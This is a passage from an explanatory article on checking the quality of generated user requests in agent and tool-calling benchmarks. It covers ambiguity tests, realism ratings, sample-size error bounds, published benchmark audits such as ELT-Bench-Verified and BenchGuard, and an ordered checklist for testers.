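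A failed round trip therefore justifies reviewing an utterance but is not enough to justify deleting it. *Switchcraft* describes a correction process that is a useful model for this review. GPT-5 suggested corrections, and the reviewer could accept a correction, decline it, or set the entry aside for manual editing. The last option covered cases where the conversation, rather than the expected call, needed correcting.

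### Is there only one correct response?

One recovered call is little evidence of whether an utterance is ambiguous, because the second model has to pick a reading even if the utterance has several. A better check is to have several people write the call independently and see whether they agree.

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELT-Bench-Verified* for a benchmark in which agents build data tables from written descriptions. The expected values for 30 columns looked wrong, so three data engineers each worked out the values from the description and the source data, without seeing the benchmark's answers or an AI auditor's proposed corrections. On average, pairs of engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns, and for six columns all three got different results. The team removed the 30 columns because any replacement values would have been arbitrary.

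The team kept another 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions, reasoning that agents should be able to handle uncertainty. One of these is for the number of matches a football team won in "the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year. The benchmark accepts only 2010/11, so an agent that picks the right season passes by luck. This column would be a better test of handling uncertainty if the agent could ask which season was meant, or if the scoring rule accepted every sensible reading.

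For the printer ticket, a tester could give three colleagues the utterance, the tool description and the date, and allow "I'd have to ask" as an answer. If two read Friday's message as meaning 11 December and one as meaning the same day, the tester can reword it, accept both dates, or make a clarifying question the expected response. Language models can do this more cheaply, but they may share tendencies, such as filling a gap with the same default value, and so agree where people wouldn't.

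### Would a user say it?

Feng and colleagues measured realism by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. For an utterance made of the tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, for example, the perplexity is 10. The perplexity of TAI3's rewordings was close to that of its plain seed requests and far below that of jailbreak prompts, which people write to make a model break its rules.

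But a language model wrote the seeds too, and the comparison includes no real requests. It shows only that the rewordings resemble other generated text and don't resemble attacks. A realistic message can also have a higher perplexity than an artificial one. For example, "printers down AGAIN need it b4 fri" may well have a higher perplexity than "I would like to create a support ticket", because typos and missing words are hard to predict.

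Language models can also rate the requests. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for realistic shopper questions that a shopping assistant answers badly. Models from three companies rated how human each question sounded from 1 to 5, and their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with human ratings (1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated).

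Three people who develop shopping assistants also rated 300 questions from 1 to 3, with real shoppers' questions mixed in. The table compares their ratings with the models' ratings of questions written by GPT-5-mini. GEPA and ACE improve the prompt for writing questions, and TAP and PAIR reword the questions.

| Source of the questions | Models' rating (1 to 5) | Experts' rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
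| Real shoppers | 4.51 | 2.69 |
| PQR | 3.66 | 2.50 |
| GEPA | 3.81 | 2.24 |
| ACE | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| TAP | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| PAIR | 1.83 | 1.51 |

The models' and experts' ratings agree on which methods are poor but not on which is best. The models rated GEPA 0.15 points higher than PQR, but this gap may be noise. Lu and colleagues report the models' average rating of real questions in four experiments, and it varies between 4.51 and 4.67 even though the questions were apparently the same each time, since their diversity scores are identical. The correlation of 0.73 may also overstate how well the models judge questions. It covers questions from every method, so part of it probably comes from telling clumsy questions from ordinary ones, which is easier than choosing between two decent wordings.

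The experts scored real shoppers' questions at 2.69, not 3. Without that comparison, a tester might have concluded that PQR's score of 2.50 was well short of realistic, when it was only 0.19 lower than the score for real questions. But Lu and colleagues don't mention hiding the source of each question from the experts, who may have been harsher on questions they knew a model had written.

A blind comparison removes this problem. A tester could shuffle 50 real requests with 50 generated ones, strip out anything that reveals their source, and have someone guess which are which. A person who can't tell them apart will get about 50 right, and has a 3% chance of getting 60 or more. The method needs real requests, which a new tool won't have, though messages to the helpdesk's human staff might work for the printer tickets.

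Even in a blind comparison, raters judge one request at a time, so they can miss that a set is too uniform. GEPA's questions got the best ratings from the models of any generated set, but they measured 32% less varied than real questions in meaning and 43% less varied in vocabulary. Raters also wouldn't notice that a set has the wrong mix of cases, such as Overnight's surplus of negations.

A realistic utterance can also be unfaithful to the original. PQR turned "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?" into "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The typos look human, but the rewording runs two questions together. When the assistant answered only that there were two audio inputs, Lu and colleagues counted this as leaving out half the answer, though some readers would see only one garbled question.

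### How many utterances to check

Nobody can read every utterance in a large test, so testers usually check a sample, such as the 50 rewordings that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reviewed. If a share *p* of all utterances is faulty, the probability that 50 random ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a sample of 50 utterances contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of utterances in the sample approximates this upper limit.

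| Utterances reviewed, none faulty | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault and that the sample is random. If reviewers notice only 80% of faults, the limit for 50 utterances rises from 5.8% to 7.3%. If a tester picks short requests instead of sampling at random, they will miss the long ones, where values tend to be left out. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) follows good practice by rating 100 random examples from each of three datasets and reporting a 95% interval for every average.

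An error rate of a few percent sounds harmless, but it can account for a large share of the failures. Suppose 4% of 1,000 utterances misstate their case and always fail, and the agent fails 5% of the rest. That makes 40 false failures and 48 real ones (5% of 960), so 40 of the 88 failures, or 45%, aren't the agent's fault. The better the agent, the larger this share becomes:

| Agent's failure rate on sound utterances | Real failures | False failures | False share of all failures |
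|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 192 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 48 | 40 | 45% |
| 1% | about 10 | 40 | 81% |

A review of 50 random utterances has a 13% chance of missing all 40 faulty ones. Reading all 88 failures would find all 40, and removing those 40 would lower the failure rate from 8.8% to the correct 5%. This works only because the example assumes that faulty utterances always fail. In practice some will pass, for example if the agent guesses the value that the utterance left out, so the tester also needs to read some of the passes.

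### What audits of finished benchmarks found

Published benchmarks often contain more errors than the 4% in this example. Text-to-SQL benchmarks closely resemble agent tests because they pair a question with a formal database query. *SALUS* (2026) cites two audits of the development set of BIRD, one of the main text-to-SQL benchmarks. One audit found 106 errors, or 6.9%, and the other found 768, or 50.1%. Both percentages imply about 1,534 questions. The difference must therefore come from how the auditors searched and what they counted as an error, so an error rate is hard to interpret without that definition.

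Errors can also remain after a correction. In a random sample of 200 examples, *SALUS* found 68 errors, 47 of which were still in an updated release.

ELT-Bench-Verified shows how much such errors can affect scores. The original benchmark compares each column of the agent's tables with expected values. When Zanoli and colleagues ran a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 660 columns failed to match. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed all its reports. Errors in the benchmark caused 33% of the mismatches.

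| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
| The scoring script rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | 23.6% |
| The description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| The expected values were wrong | 30 | 4.5% |

In one column, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, but the benchmark's expected value was 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. In another, the agent had to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the expected values fit only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

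Correcting the script and removing the 30 columns raised the agent's success rate from 22.7% to 32.5%. A second agent rose from 20.2% to the same 32.5%, so the apparent gap between the two disappeared. The corrections were unlikely to lower either score, because the audit investigated only failures. Engineers did check 15 columns that had passed and found no errors, but that result is still consistent with an error rate of 18% among passing columns.

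The benchmark may also be to blame for more than a third of the failures. The engineers examined 15 columns that even the corrected script rejected and judged 7 of them equivalent to the expected values. But the paper also reports that the engineers disagreed with the script on all 15, which contradicts that count.

As described earlier, the experts who worked with Vaghasiya and colleagues overturned 92 of 496 verdicts in tool-calling benchmarks. They examined results that had been singled out for review, so the rate across all results may differ.

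Automated auditing could make such checks routine. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and computer environment set-up all at once and has it look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped to validate the tasks. One instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another asked for drugs in a chemical notation, while the scoring script looked for their ordinary names.

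A test of how much BenchGuard misses used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. The best single model identified 13 exactly, and five models together identified 20. The whole audit cost less than $15. The models produced 383 findings, many of them minor or duplicates, but sorting through those that didn't match a known problem took less than an hour.

All five models also caught a problem that the experts had missed, a reference solution that drops two samples even though the instruction never mentions dropping them. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a solution stop noticing the choices built into it. The same could easily happen with utterances, since a reviewer who has just read `priority=3` may not notice that the user never mentions a priority.

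BenchGuard doesn't cover open-ended conversations or actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, so these results are only indirect evidence for agent tests. But a single tool call has fewer parts to compare than a data analysis, which should make contradictions easier to find.

Audits can go wrong too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether formatting changes affect benchmark scores. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the changes reached the scoring program, which built its prompts separately. The changes therefore couldn't have affected the scores, but a careless auditor might have concluded from the stable scores that the models were robust.

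### An order for the checks

A tester can combine these methods so that cheap checks come first and people read only what needs reading:

1. **Check the structured test case before writing the utterance.** No wording can rescue a support ticket with a status of 302, and ELT-Bench's 30 faulty columns had to go because nobody could agree on the right values. If a program produced the expected outcome, use a different one to verify it.
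2. **Compare the utterance with the case, one parameter at a time.** A program can find exact matches, which may be leaks, and an LLM judge can quote the words for everything else. Plant some errors first to see how many the judge catches, because IBM's 89% agreement doesn't reveal this.
3. **Have several models look for contradictions across the whole test.** Give them the utterance, the tool description, the context, the expected response and the scoring rule. In BenchGuard's trial, five models found 20 of the 24 known problems and the best single model found 13.
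4. **Run a round trip, and use it only to flag utterances.** Choose models that aren't among the agents in the test. Deleting every failure would remove valid requests that are merely hard, the bias that Zeng and colleagues warn about.
5. **Have people write the call for each flagged utterance and for a random sample of the rest.** They should do this before they see the expected call, as the three data engineers did, and "I'd have to ask" should be a permitted answer. A clean sample of 300 limits the error rate to about 1%.
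6. **Compare the set with real requests, without telling the raters which are which.** Include the real ones in the ratings, since even real shoppers' questions scored only 2.69 out of 3 with PQR's experts. Then compare the variety of the two sets, where GEPA's realistic questions fell short.
7. **Run the agents, then read every failure and a random sample of passes.** With 4% faulty utterances and a good agent, nearly half of the failures can be false. The passes matter because an audit of failures alone can't find undeserved ones.
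8. **Repeat the checks after every correction.** Most of the errors that *SALUS* found had survived an update. Log the exact text that each agent receives, too, so that a corrected utterance doesn't go the way of the formatting changes that never reached the scorer.
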